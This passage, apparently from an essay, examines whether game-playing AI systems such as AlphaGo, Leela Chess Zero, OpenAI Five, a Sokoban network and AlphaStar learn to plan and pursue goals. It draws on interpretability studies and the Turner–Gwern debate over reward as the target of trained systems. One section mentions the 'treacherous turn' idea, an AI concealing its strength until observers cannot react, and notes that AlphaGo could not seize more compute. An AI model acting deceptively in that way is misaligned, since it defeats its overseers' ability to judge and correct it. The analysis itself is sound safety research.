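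Search during play mattered much less in the Atari games. Scores improved only slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100. The network did well even when it chose its actions without looking ahead, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that it had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. Further search may also have added little because the model of the games was less accurate. Search still made a difference during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, a version of MuZero with a model-free training method and no search learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

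MuZero therefore weakened one sceptical reply to AlphaZero, because it learned to predict what follows from an action instead of relying on a programmer for that knowledge. Programmers still supplied the procedure that used these predictions and the reward that defined success.

### Playing to win, not for points

The best evidence for coherence in AlphaGo's play came from moves that looked like mistakes. In Go, a half-point lead is enough to win. Suppose one move leads to a 20-point win 90% of the time, and another leads to a half-point win 95% of the time. A player who prefers large leads would choose the first, but AlphaGo's search favours the second because its training counted only wins and losses. Lee Sedol may have been losing steadily for most of each of his first two games against AlphaGo, although some professionals who analysed them thought he had been doing well until late in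 the game.

While the match was still going on, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, drew a general lesson in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016). He recalled that people used to explain the moves of early chess programs by their quirks, such as a tendency to move the queen or poor handling of the centre. These explanations stopped helping as the programs improved. Observers could then do no better than to expect whatever move would in fact lead to a win, as if the program were a time machine that had checked the future. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could predict a systematic difference between the program and the time machine would have found a weakness in the program, though he did not think the programs worked like time machines.

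Such programs count as goal-directed by the predictive test from *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. The sacrificed points strengthen the case because they distinguish trying to win from trying to take territory, which usually go together. A player following rules of thumb such as "take more territory" would have no reason to give up territory for safety. The goal of maximising the chance of winning explains both these sacrifices and the ordinary moves.

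Yudkowsky also saw an accidental resemblance to the treacherous turn, because human observers did not realise AlphaGo was winning until it was too late. He did not think AlphaGo was hiding its strength, since it had trained against copies of itself and probably had no model of human opponents.

Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game with a series of strange moves, and Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss at least partly invalidated what he had written. He now thought the program was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that its games might have looked close because of a quirk of the Monte Carlo algorithm. He had expected explanations of this kind to be useless for strong programs. He still applied his argument to chess, where machines had been far better than humans for years. His caution about Go proved justified, since researchers later built opponents that reliably beat programs much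 stronger than this AlphaGo.

AlphaGo also gave up some points without making its win any safer. Observers of its games against itself noticed that the leading side often let a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to half a point in the last few moves, when it would have won anyway. A half-point win and a ten-point win earned the same reward in training, so once victory was certain, training did not favour good moves over careless ones. Only surrendered points that make a win safer are evidence that a system maximises its chance of winning.

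AlphaGo Zero maximised its probability of winning. Because chess games can end in draws, AlphaZero instead maximised its expected result, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose a program must choose between a certain draw and a gamble with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. A program that maximises its probability of winning takes the gamble, since a draw gives it no chance of winning. AlphaZero takes the draw, because the gamble is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Both choices are coherent, and the programs differ only because people scored the results differently.

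### Who supplied the planning and the goal?

Sceptics can accept all this and still deny that it shows what training produces. Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go they had given AlphaGo Zero to show how little there was. The list contained the rules for simulating moves, the scoring of finished games, the set of legal moves, the grid shape of the board and the game's symmetries. This is very little human expertise, but for the question of agency it matters that the list includes what each action leads to and what counts as success. The engineers also wrote the search that connects the two. On this view, AlphaZero is a much better route planner, coherent because people designed it to be, and it leaves open whether a network would develop planning or lasting aims if nobody had built them in.

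I think this reply refutes the claim that AlphaZero is an example of goals emerging from training. It is less reassuring about future AI, because dangerous planning would be just as dangerous if developers designed it. Search added more than 2,000 Elo points in Go, which gave the developers an excellent reason to include it. Other developers will have similar reasons wherever they can simulate the results of actions and measure success. The small gains from search in Atari suggest that this incentive varies a lot between tasks.

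Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that reward is not what a trained system aims at. In model-free reinforcement learning, reward strengthens some behaviours during training, but the finished network need not represent or seek it. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, objected that such arguments treat model-free methods as the whole of reinforcement learning and mention AlphaZero in a footnote as an awkward exception. People plan and reason, and Gwern expected advanced AI to do so too. Gwern saw model-free learning as only the first step towards such systems, and in many ways the least important one.

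Turner replied that AlphaZero is no exception. Its search relies mostly on the network's value estimates, which may track something that correlated with winning in training, such as capturing pieces. He would agree that the reward was the system's target if most of its power came from searching on the reward directly. Gwern answered that this becomes true as the search grows. A large enough tree reaches finished games, which the program scores by the actual rules, so errors in the network's estimates stop mattering and the network only provides shortcuts for the search. He added that such programs give up territory or pieces when ahead and take big risks when behind, as one would expect if only the result counts.

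The disagreement is partly about how much the systems search. A Go board has 361 points, so there are 361 × 360 = 129,960 ways to place the first two stones, while 1,600 simulations add at most 1,600 positions to the tree. Early in a game, the search never gets near the end, so every choice depends on learned predictions of who will win. Late in a game, the search can reach final positions and use the real score.

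If someone reversed the rules of Go but kept the old network, the program would therefore behave much like the conventional chess program after checkmate becomes a loss. It would try to lose points in the last few moves but still build territory in the opening. With more simulations, it would start trying to lose earlier in the game, but no computer could search far enough to make it do so from the first move. Gwern is right about what the program would do with unlimited search, but Turner is right about most of the moves in an actual game. However long it runs, the search considers only legal moves, so AlphaZero could not choose to seize more computing power.

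### Looking inside a chess network

To find out whether the network looks ahead by itself, researchers had to study one with its search switched off. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied how the network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built on AlphaZero's design, arrives at a move in a single pass. Without search, the network plays at a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a *transformer*, the type of network used in language models. It keeps a separate list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares and updates all of them through 15 layers.

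The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles, selected from 900,000, that Leela's network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice, even though the rook doesn't reach that square until White's next move.

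Their main test was *activation patching*. The team altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this to the landing square of the player's second move reduced the *log odds* of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential of the 61 squares with no obvious role in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

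They also found a component in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the square where the player's second move lands to the square where the first move lands. They cut this connection by setting one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to lower a 50% chance of the correct move to 18% or less. They then trained a *decoder*, a small model that predicts a chosen fact from another network's internal activity. It identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when trained on a network with random parameters.

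The patching and the cut connection are more important than the decoder result, because a decoder might pick up information that the network never uses, whereas interfering with information about the future move changed the move Leela chose. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they selected puzzles in which it was especially likely to. In 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. The experiments followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not show whether the network compares alternatives, and they did not uncover the exact procedure it uses.

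Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how Leela handles alternatives, using 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Disturbing the activations for a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it compares the two lines. Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh counting both players' moves, though the furthest traces were faint.

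Other results fit planning less well. A decoder could find some information about the landing squares of the opponent's replies, but those squares had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. A search program like AlphaZero's has to take these replies into account at every step. The component that carries information back from later moves also responded to particular arrangements of squares, regardless of where they came in the sequence. One example was a capture on the square where the player had just moved. Cruz concluded that the experiments could not settle whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The two may not be sharply different in a network that has to do everything in 15 layers.

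Leela's training also complicates the claim that look-ahead arose by itself. Nobody programmed look-ahead into the network, but the network learned to match the results of a tree search, as AlphaZero's did. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from an earlier model's searches. Their result shows that a network can learn some look-ahead from search output, but not that it would do so from wins and losses alone.

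A later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), found that Leela sometimes works out the right move but chooses another. It adapted a technique that shows which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped at a given layer. Play gets stronger with depth, but in many puzzles an earlier layer gives the right move and the final layers replace it. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, the study collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, including some checkmates in two moves, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

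When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles, they found the same signs of look-ahead. The future moves still affected the network's output, and a decoder could identify the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The network seemed to fail because it avoided risky moves. Of the correct solutions, 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

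That figure supports their explanation but may overstate how specific it is. In a general collection of puzzles, the same adjustment solved about a third of those that no layer had got right before, so it did more than uncover answers the network had already found. Puzzles tend to reward aggression, so making any player bolder should help. The adjustment also made the network fail some puzzles it had previously solved, and the team tested it on only one network. But pushing the activations in random directions helped far less, so the network's caution probably explains a good part of the failures.

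The override did not come from the training target, since Leela's training search gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average when the team ran it on the forgotten puzzles. The network had probably learned a preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games, and it applied this preference in rare positions where it was wrong. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. A coherent agent that wanted to win would not choose like this. With enough simulations, the complete engine finds the right moves, so in these positions its choices match its own estimates only after the human-written search has run.

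## Can a network learn to plan when nobody builds planning in?

Leela's network learned to look ahead a little, but it was trained on the choices of a search program. OpenAI Five used a small search to help pick its characters before a match, but it used no search in training or to choose its actions during play. If its network planned, it had learned to do so from rewards.

### How OpenAI Five learned to play long matches

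Five copies of one network controlled the team's five characters, or *heroes*. The core of the network was an *LSTM*, a component whose memory is a long list of numbers, called its *hidden state*, that it updates at each step and carries into the next. The copies shared 159 million parameters, but each kept its own memory. According to Berner and colleagues, each copy received about 16,000 numbers describing what its team could see every 0.133 seconds, and chose one action. OpenAI Five did not use *hierarchical* reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets sub-tasks, such as taking a tower, and another part carries them out. However, hand-written scripts handled a few jobs, including what the heroes bought.

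OpenAI trained the network with *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), a standard model-free method. PPO makes an action more likely if the results that followed were better than the value estimate, and it limits how far a single update can change the policy. The network played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones.

The machines that ran the games sent off 34-second pieces for training without waiting for the match to end, and the value estimate was used in place of everything that came later. Suppose a team destroys a tower in minute 15 and wins in minute 40. The network has learned from earlier matches that teams with more towers tend to win, so its value estimate rises as soon as the tower falls, and training strengthens the actions that led to this. Training never has to trace the win back to the attack. A policy trained this way can act as if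 it foresaw the win without working out, at the time, what the attack will lead to.

The discount factor determined how much distant rewards counted. Its final value was γ = 1 − 1/6300, so a reward *n* steps away has the weight

γ<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−n/6300</sup>

Berner and colleagues summarise this as a *horizon*, the length of a step divided by 1 − γ:

H = 0.133 s × 6300 ≈ 840 s = 14 minutes

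A reward one minute (450 steps) away keeps 93% of its weight. At 14 minutes (6,300 steps) it keeps about 37%, and at 45 minutes, the length of a typical match, about 4%. The weight halves roughly every ten minutes. OpenAI pointed out in 2018 that the longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second.

To test whether the long horizon helped, Berner and colleagues took a skilled version trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with several different horizons. Versions with longer horizons won more games against the starting version, though the gains shrank towards the longest horizons, 6 to 12 minutes. The team concluded that training could find actions that maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead. This is good evidence about the training method, but the finished network's patient play might still come from habit rather than planning.

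People also gave the network considerable help finding long-term strategies. Its reward included points for gold, kills and similar signs of progress, which OpenAI chose using its knowledge of the game. In an earlier one-against-one experiment, OpenAI rewarded only wins and losses, and the network learned about ten times more slowly but still reached the level of semi-professional players. When training the network for the five-hero game, OpenAI also assigned heroes to random parts of the map at the start of a match and penalised them for leaving too soon. This exposed the network to arrangements of heroes that it might never have tried otherwise, so its use of the map is a little less surprising.

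### Results against professionals and the public

In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two of three games against a team made up mostly of former professionals. OpenAI (2018) reported that it lost the third after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. Later that month, it lost both its games against top players at the Dota 2 world championship in Vancouver. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reported that the system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. The games lasted 51 and 45 minutes.

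After these defeats, OpenAI kept the method fundamentally the same but trained the network for longer, using eight times as much computing power in total. In April 2019, after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, the network beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI wrote that it had expected to need ideas such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, but that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

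The public then had four days to look for weaknesses. The first human win came only after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* says that OpenAI had switched learning off, so a team could reuse a successful strategy. One team won ten of the 42 games that OpenAI Five lost, as Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported, and only three other teams won three in a row.

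An esports news report, *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*, describes how the ten-win team played. Its members avoided group fights, at which OpenAI Five excelled, and spread out to attack buildings in different parts of the map. They killed the computer-controlled soldiers that OpenAI Five needed nearby to do much damage to a building. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before running away. OpenAI Five's weakness against this tactic was much like the one that *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* had forecast from the way the network trained. The team also bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had exposed the Ancient, the building whose loss ends the game, they destroyed it quickly because OpenAI Five did too little to defend it.

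The failure to defend the Ancient is particularly hard to explain if the network was working out how to win, since looking a few seconds ahead would have shown that nothing else mattered. It is easier to explain if the network had learned good responses to the attacks its own copies made, and those copies seldom attacked this way. However, hand-written scripts may have contributed to some of its weaknesses. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, acknowledged that the scripts were a clear weakness that further training would not fix, but he counted invisibility among the things the network could still learn.

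Brockman also stressed that nobody had found the kind of easily executed trick that defeats hand-programmed bots. But the public could not try the game's full range of strategies. Only 17 of its 117 heroes were available, and a participant in an online discussion of the OG match pointed out that these did not include the heroes best suited to spreading out and attacking undefended buildings. The 99.4% success rate therefore shows that the learned play was robust within this smaller game, but many of the situations that would have tested it hardest could not arise.

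### Competing explanations

In its June 2018 announcement, OpenAI treated long-term planning as already achieved. The result surprised Rohin Shah, who offered several explanations without settling on one. Dota 2 might have so few realistic strategies, perhaps thousands, that a network with this much practice could memorise them one by one. Reinforcement learning might be able to produce procedures that reason logically, though he wouldn't bet on it. Or the network might win by controlling its heroes better from moment to moment, with just enough strategy to keep up. In that case, researchers had been right that long-term planning was still out of reach.

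Later versions make the last explanation less likely to be complete. In June 2018, the network reacted to events in 80 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person. The version that beat OG took 217 milliseconds, so it had lost most of its advantage in reaction speed, yet it played better. It could still see everything visible to its team at once and time its actions precisely.

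Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, proposed a version of the memorisation story in *Thoughts on Esport AIs*, written before the matches against professionals. He contrasted OpenAI Five with AlphaGo, which explored many lines of play before each move. OpenAI Five's network had to contain everything needed for a long-term strategy, with no explicit model of how the game would unfold. Ngo therefore distinguished having plans from planning. He thought the network was intelligent enough to follow plans, but "it's the training process that is the planner". He compared this with Dennett's view that animals can behave competently without understanding why, because evolution has done the planning for them. A player with quick, accurate control might need only to recognise a few dozen strategic patterns and respond well to each.

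Ngo predicted from this that even if OpenAI Five beat professionals, somebody would find a strange strategy that beat it once the public could play. He then learned that amateurs had already done this to the one-against-one version. His prediction came true at the public event in 2019, though only one team beat OpenAI Five consistently. If he was right, this was good news for safety in the short and medium term, because systems could become much better than people at complex tasks and still fail in novel environments. He added that an agent that did learn to plan might quickly become very good at it.

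Gwern suspected a more specific flaw, noting in *OpenAI Five Benchmark* (August 2018) that the network concentrated heavily on the early game and that its training method should make very long-range planning hard to learn. If so, opponents could survive the initial rush and win later. Many viewers of the lost third game thought the heroes had no coherent strategy in the middle and at the end, and one commentator described many outright errors. The two defeats in Vancouver, in which OpenAI Five did well early and lost late, fit this suspicion.

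They also fit a simpler explanation, lack of practice. A system that usually wins or loses early rarely plays long games, and even more rarely has to recover from a bad start with badly chosen heroes. Berner and colleagues report that early versions could not recover after falling behind, while later versions responded by avoiding fights and gathering resources. After the OG match, Gwern asked whether OpenAI had repaired the network's long-term strategy or had only improved its early game so much that OG never got to test that strategy. In the second game, OG lost towers within about ten minutes.

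Members of the OpenAI team were less certain in conversation than in their announcements. During a public question session in April 2019, a player wrote that the system seemed unable to anticipate moves or plan for the long term in the games that humans won. Susan Zhang of OpenAI replied that it was hard to compare the system's approach with human reasoning. She pointed to the first OG game, when the network estimated its chance of winning at 95% although most people thought the game was even, and the estimate soon proved right. But a network can evaluate a position accurately without having a plan for it, as AlphaZero's network does when it estimates a position's value.

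Another team member was most surprised by how easily the network learned things the team had expected to be extremely hard, such as moving heroes around the map early in the game despite the immediate disadvantage. He concluded that people tend to overrate the complexity of what they do. The network was unexpectedly bad at placing *wards*, items that let a team see part of the map. Heroes sometimes dropped four on the same spot, and Zhang theorized that they were making room for more valuable items. Jonathan Raiman, also of OpenAI, said that measuring long-term planning was "definitely confounded with other aspects of gameplay". His best evidence came from the network's memory.

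### Decoding the future from OpenAI Five's memory

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, reasoned that the LSTM's memory was one of the few things that could keep the network's actions consistent over longer stretches of a match. If the network had plans, its memory should contain information about them. They trained decoders, each a small multilayer network, to predict the match's future from the LSTM's hidden state. The targets included future gold and kills, where a hero would go, how its wealth would rank in the team, and which side would win. The most important targets for the question of planning were *team objectives*, such as the hero helping to destroy a particular enemy tower, and *enemy objectives*, in which the other side destroys one of the team's buildings.

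The decoders trained alongside the network on the same 34-second pieces, so the correct answer often lay beyond the end of the piece. Raiman and colleagues solved this by working backwards. For events such as the fall of a tower, the label at step *t* was

y<sub>t</sub> = max(γ × y<sub>t+1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the event happens at that step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900, which corresponds to a horizon of two minutes. If the piece ended before the event, the decoder's prediction at the last step stood in for the missing later steps. For example, if a tower will fall in 60 seconds and the piece ends in 30, an accurate decoder outputs about 0.78 at the end of the piece. Discounting that value over the 30 seconds leading up to it gives the present moment a label of 0.78 × 0.78 ≈ 0.61. A high value therefore means the event is likely and close.

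The team used 4,000 games of self-play to choose the threshold above which a decoder's output counted as predicting an event, then tested the decoders on another 1,000 games. They measured how many real events the decoders caught and the F1 score, which also penalises false alarms. They repeated this with versions of the network from different points in training. Predictions of team objectives were best after about 10,000 updates of the network, while predictions of enemy objectives kept improving until training ended at 56,000. The decoders also made their first correct prediction earlier when the network had trained for longer. The team concluded that the network planned objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

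In the first game of the OG match, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then, the decoders also predicted an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, but stopped predicting it when an enemy hero came to defend the tower. In another scene, they predicted that a hero would die, but it narrowly escaped.

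Raiman and colleagues also looked at the list of numbers the network used to represent each of the game's items and abilities. At the start of training, items or abilities with similar functions had lists no more alike than those of other pairs, but their lists became more alike as training went on. This suggests that the network could apply what it had learned about one ability to another, though it is not direct evidence about planning.

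Berner and colleagues explain that training the decoders left the main network unchanged, except for a very weak signal from the prediction of who would win. So information about future objectives was in the network's memory as a result of learning to play. But it could be there without any planning. A human spectator who sees five heroes walking towards a weakly defended tower can predict an attack without knowing anyone's intentions. The network receives the positions of all visible heroes, and its memory will reflect them, so a decoder might predict the attack in the same way.

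To rule this out, one could train a second set of decoders given only the current state of the game, and check whether the decoders that read the network's memory do better. Raiman and colleagues report no such comparison. Even if the memory decoders did clearly better, the result would not be conclusive, because the memory also contains information about earlier states of the game, such as which way a hidden enemy was heading. A fair comparison would have to give the second set that history too.

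The same method also predicted enemy objectives, such as the enemy destroying a building, and it got better at this throughout training. These predictions cannot come from reading a plan to destroy the building, because the network has no such plan and no access to the enemy's memory. The decoders can therefore predict events that the team does not plan to bring about, so their success with the team's own objectives is weak evidence of a plan.

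A forecast in the memory may also have no effect on what the network does. Imagine a network that always attacks the nearest tower. A decoder could predict its target a minute in advance, even though the network never compares one tower with another. When an enemy hero arrives and the prediction disappears, the network may have dropped a plan, or the forecast may have changed only because a defended tower is less likely to fall. As with Leela, researchers can tell these cases apart by altering the network's internal activity. If the heroes go to the top of the map when the activity is changed so that the decoder predicts an attack there, the network uses the information. Raiman and colleagues did not try this, but others have since done it with a much smaller game.

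### Planning in a box-pushing puzzle

In *Sokoban*, a player must push four boxes onto four marked squares in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. New levels have new layouts, so a memorised sequence of moves is useless.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on this puzzle with model-free reinforcement learning. Their best design had three LSTM layers whose memory was laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. It ran through all three layers three times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of unseen levels. A design with a learned simulator of the future solved 84%, and one with ordinary LSTMs, whose memory has no spatial layout, solved 74%. When the team raised the number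 of boxes from four to seven, the best network's success rate fell by only 3.5%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively few examples, and do better when it has more time to compute. To test the last of these, they made trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the networks could keep computing while the board stayed the same. Networks with a spatial memory then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty, but an ordinary LSTM did not improve. A lookup table would not improve either, because it gives the same answer regardless of the wait.

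*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the experiment with a very similar network. The benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then grew for hard levels and shrank for medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve more of the medium ones without waiting.

Extra time might help a network for reasons other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues looked inside one of these networks in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They counted the network as planning only if it formed sequences of possible future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let the result influence what it did. They guessed that, for each square, the network might track the direction, if any, from which the player would next step onto it and the direction, if any, in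 which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these directions form a map of arrows that shows where the player and the boxes will go.

They used the simplest kind of decoder, a linear probe. The network's memory holds 32 numbers for each square in each layer. For each of the five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), the probe multiplies these numbers by a separate set of 32 weights and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. With only 160 weights, the probe has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The team trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000.

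Bush and colleagues made a comparison missing from the OpenAI Five study by training the same kind of probe on the raw contents of the board. This probe did far worse than the probes trained on the network's memory. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input improved the raw-board probe considerably but hardly improved the memory probes. So each square's part of the memory already contained most of what a probe could find in the neighbouring squares' parts.

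The whole board is visible in Sokoban and nothing happens by chance, so a powerful enough decoder could solve the puzzle from the board and predict most of a good player's moves. The raw board therefore contains much the same information in principle. The probes' advantage shows that the network had already turned the layout into a route and stored that route where a very simple calculation could find it.

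The routes also developed in ways that resemble a search. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They often grew both forward from a box and backward from a target, and along several paths at once. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps at the start, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows came to match its later behaviour more closely. In some levels, the network first laid out an obvious route that was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In others, it adapted its route when walls appeared or disappeared. These examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and they are weaker than the other evidence because the team picked them out for illustration.

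To test whether the network uses the arrows, the team built levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. They then changed its memory while it played. On squares along the short route, they added the probe's 32 weights for "never", which makes the probe predict that nothing will pass there. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads onto it. They left the rest of the long route for the network to work out. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

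The team did this in 200 levels where the player could take more than one route and 200 where a box could be pushed along more than one route. For comparison, they repeated it with random numbers of about the same overall size.

| Route changed | Numbers added | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
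| Box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random numbers also worked sometimes, though results varied widely from one set to another, so disturbing the short route can be enough to divert the network. But the trained probes' numbers worked much more often in every layer. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows on squares they had not altered also changed to form a new route, so the intervention probably did not just force one move after another.

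Finally, the team compared versions of the network from the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could decode future moves from a version's memory, the more extra levels it solved when given time to compute. The correlation was strong, as one would expect if the network used that time to improve its routes. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that a network learned to plan without a search program to run or imitate.

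### From Sokoban to Dota 2

This result refutes the strongest form of scepticism about OpenAI Five, that model-free training can produce only reflexes. OpenAI Five trained with a related method, had a memory it could update over many steps, and had plenty of time to compute, since each copy of the network ran about 450 times a minute. So there is no general reason it could not have learned to plan. But whether it did depends partly on what its task demanded and what its design made easy, and the two systems differ greatly in both.

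Planning in detail offers less of an advantage in Dota 2 than in Sokoban. Every Sokoban level is new and many mistakes are permanent, so players who don't look ahead do badly. Dota 2 always takes place on the same map, and a team can often recover from a poor decision, so practised responses can take a player further. A Sokoban player can also see everything that affects its route, while a Dota 2 team often can't see its opponents, so a route worked out a minute in advance may be useless by the time the heroes arrive.

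The Sokoban network's design also suited planning. Its memory matched the board square by square, so a route could spread from each square to the next. OpenAI Five's memory was a single list of 4,096 numbers with no spatial layout. That is closer to the ordinary LSTM that did worse at Sokoban and gained nothing from extra time, although OpenAI Five's LSTM was part of a much larger system with far more training. Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, so the spatial LSTM is not the only design that can support planning. They say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

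OpenAI Five's training also did little to directly teach it to hold a plan in memory. Training adjusted how the LSTM used its memory based on effects over only 16 steps, or about two seconds. A plan to attack a tower a minute later would have to stay in memory for some 450 steps, and training could not trace the attack's success back to the moment the network stored the plan. The network might still have learned indirectly to store such plans, or it might have chosen the same target afresh at every step from the positions of the heroes. In the second case, its behaviour would look consistent because the situation changed slowly.

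An intervention like the one in Sokoban could distinguish these possibilities. The decoders for OpenAI Five had several layers, so they don't directly give a vector to add to the hidden state for "attack the top tower", but researchers could train linear probes for the same objectives. They could then alter the hidden state once, early in the heroes' approach to a different target. If the network had stored a plan, the heroes should change course and keep to the new target. If it instead recomputed the target from each new observation, the effect should fade within a few steps and the heroes should continue towards the old target.

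## Was AlphaStar a strategist or a collection of rehearsed openings?

AlphaStar, like OpenAI Five, chose its actions using a network with an LSTM memory and no search program. But it first learned by imitating human players, who had already worked out good StarCraft II openings, and then hundreds of versions of it trained by playing one another. Any strategy in its play could therefore have come from human players, from competition between versions, or from reasoning inside the network during the match.

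A StarCraft player controls one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), each with its own units and buildings. Players call the order in which they construct these a *build*. Each build does well against some others and badly against the rest, and players can't see most of what their opponent is doing. Good players therefore *scout*, sending units to see what the opponent has built, and then change their own build in response.

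### From human games to reinforcement learning

Vinyals and colleagues trained one network for each race. Each network first learned to predict people's actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the rankings, then in 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Imitation alone produced a player that ranked above 84% of human players.

The network usually also received a summary of the player's strategy in the recorded game. The summary listed the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, as well as the units, buildings and upgrades from the whole game. This let one network learn many builds, and the team could request a particular build by supplying its summary.

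Reinforcement learning then rewarded the network with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The team used no discount factor, so a win counted the same however long it took. To keep the network using human strategies, training also penalised it for departing from the imitation network's choices. In some games it also received a reward for following a build drawn at random from the human records.

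The team had a good reason to use human data. A network that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so trial and error will steer it back to ground units before it learns to use aircraft well. In a smaller experiment with one race and one map, the method with all its uses of human data reached an Elo rating of 1,540, while a version with no human data reached only 149.

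AlphaStar therefore did not have to discover its builds from scratch. Rewarding it for following a random build may also have made it worse at adapting, since it earned the reward for completing that build even when the opponent's play called for a different one. In its rated games, the network received no summary and chose its own strategy.

### Why AlphaStar needed a league

Ordinary self-play works badly in StarCraft because no single strategy beats all others. DeepMind illustrated this problem using rock-paper-scissors. If a network mostly plays rock, training against its own copies teaches it to play paper, then scissors, and then rock again. Each change helps against the latest opponent, but the network makes no overall progress and may lose the ability to beat its earlier versions. In the smaller experiment, pure self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the mixed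 method's rating. But its win rate against whichever past version beat it most often averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixed method.

A simple remedy is to practise equally against all past versions, but this wastes many games on opponents that the network already beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead chose opponent B with probability

P(B) = (1 − w<sub>B</sub>)<sup>p</sup> / Σ (1 − w<sub>C</sub>)<sup>p</sup>

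Here w<sub>B</sub> is the share of games that the learning network wins against B, and the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The exponent p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With p = 2 and three candidates, the calculation is:

| Learning network's win rate | Weight, (1 − win rate)² | Share of practice games |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% |

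The rule matters most for rare but effective tricks. Imagine a network that always beats 99 of its 100 past opponents and always loses to the last. If it practised equally against all of them, it would win 99% of its games and meet the trick in 1%. Under this rule, it would play only the opponent it cannot beat. Practice against a hopelessly strong opponent can also be a waste, so for struggling networks the team used the weight w × (1 − w), which favours even matches. In the earlier example, that would give the three opponents 18%, 50% and 32% of the games.

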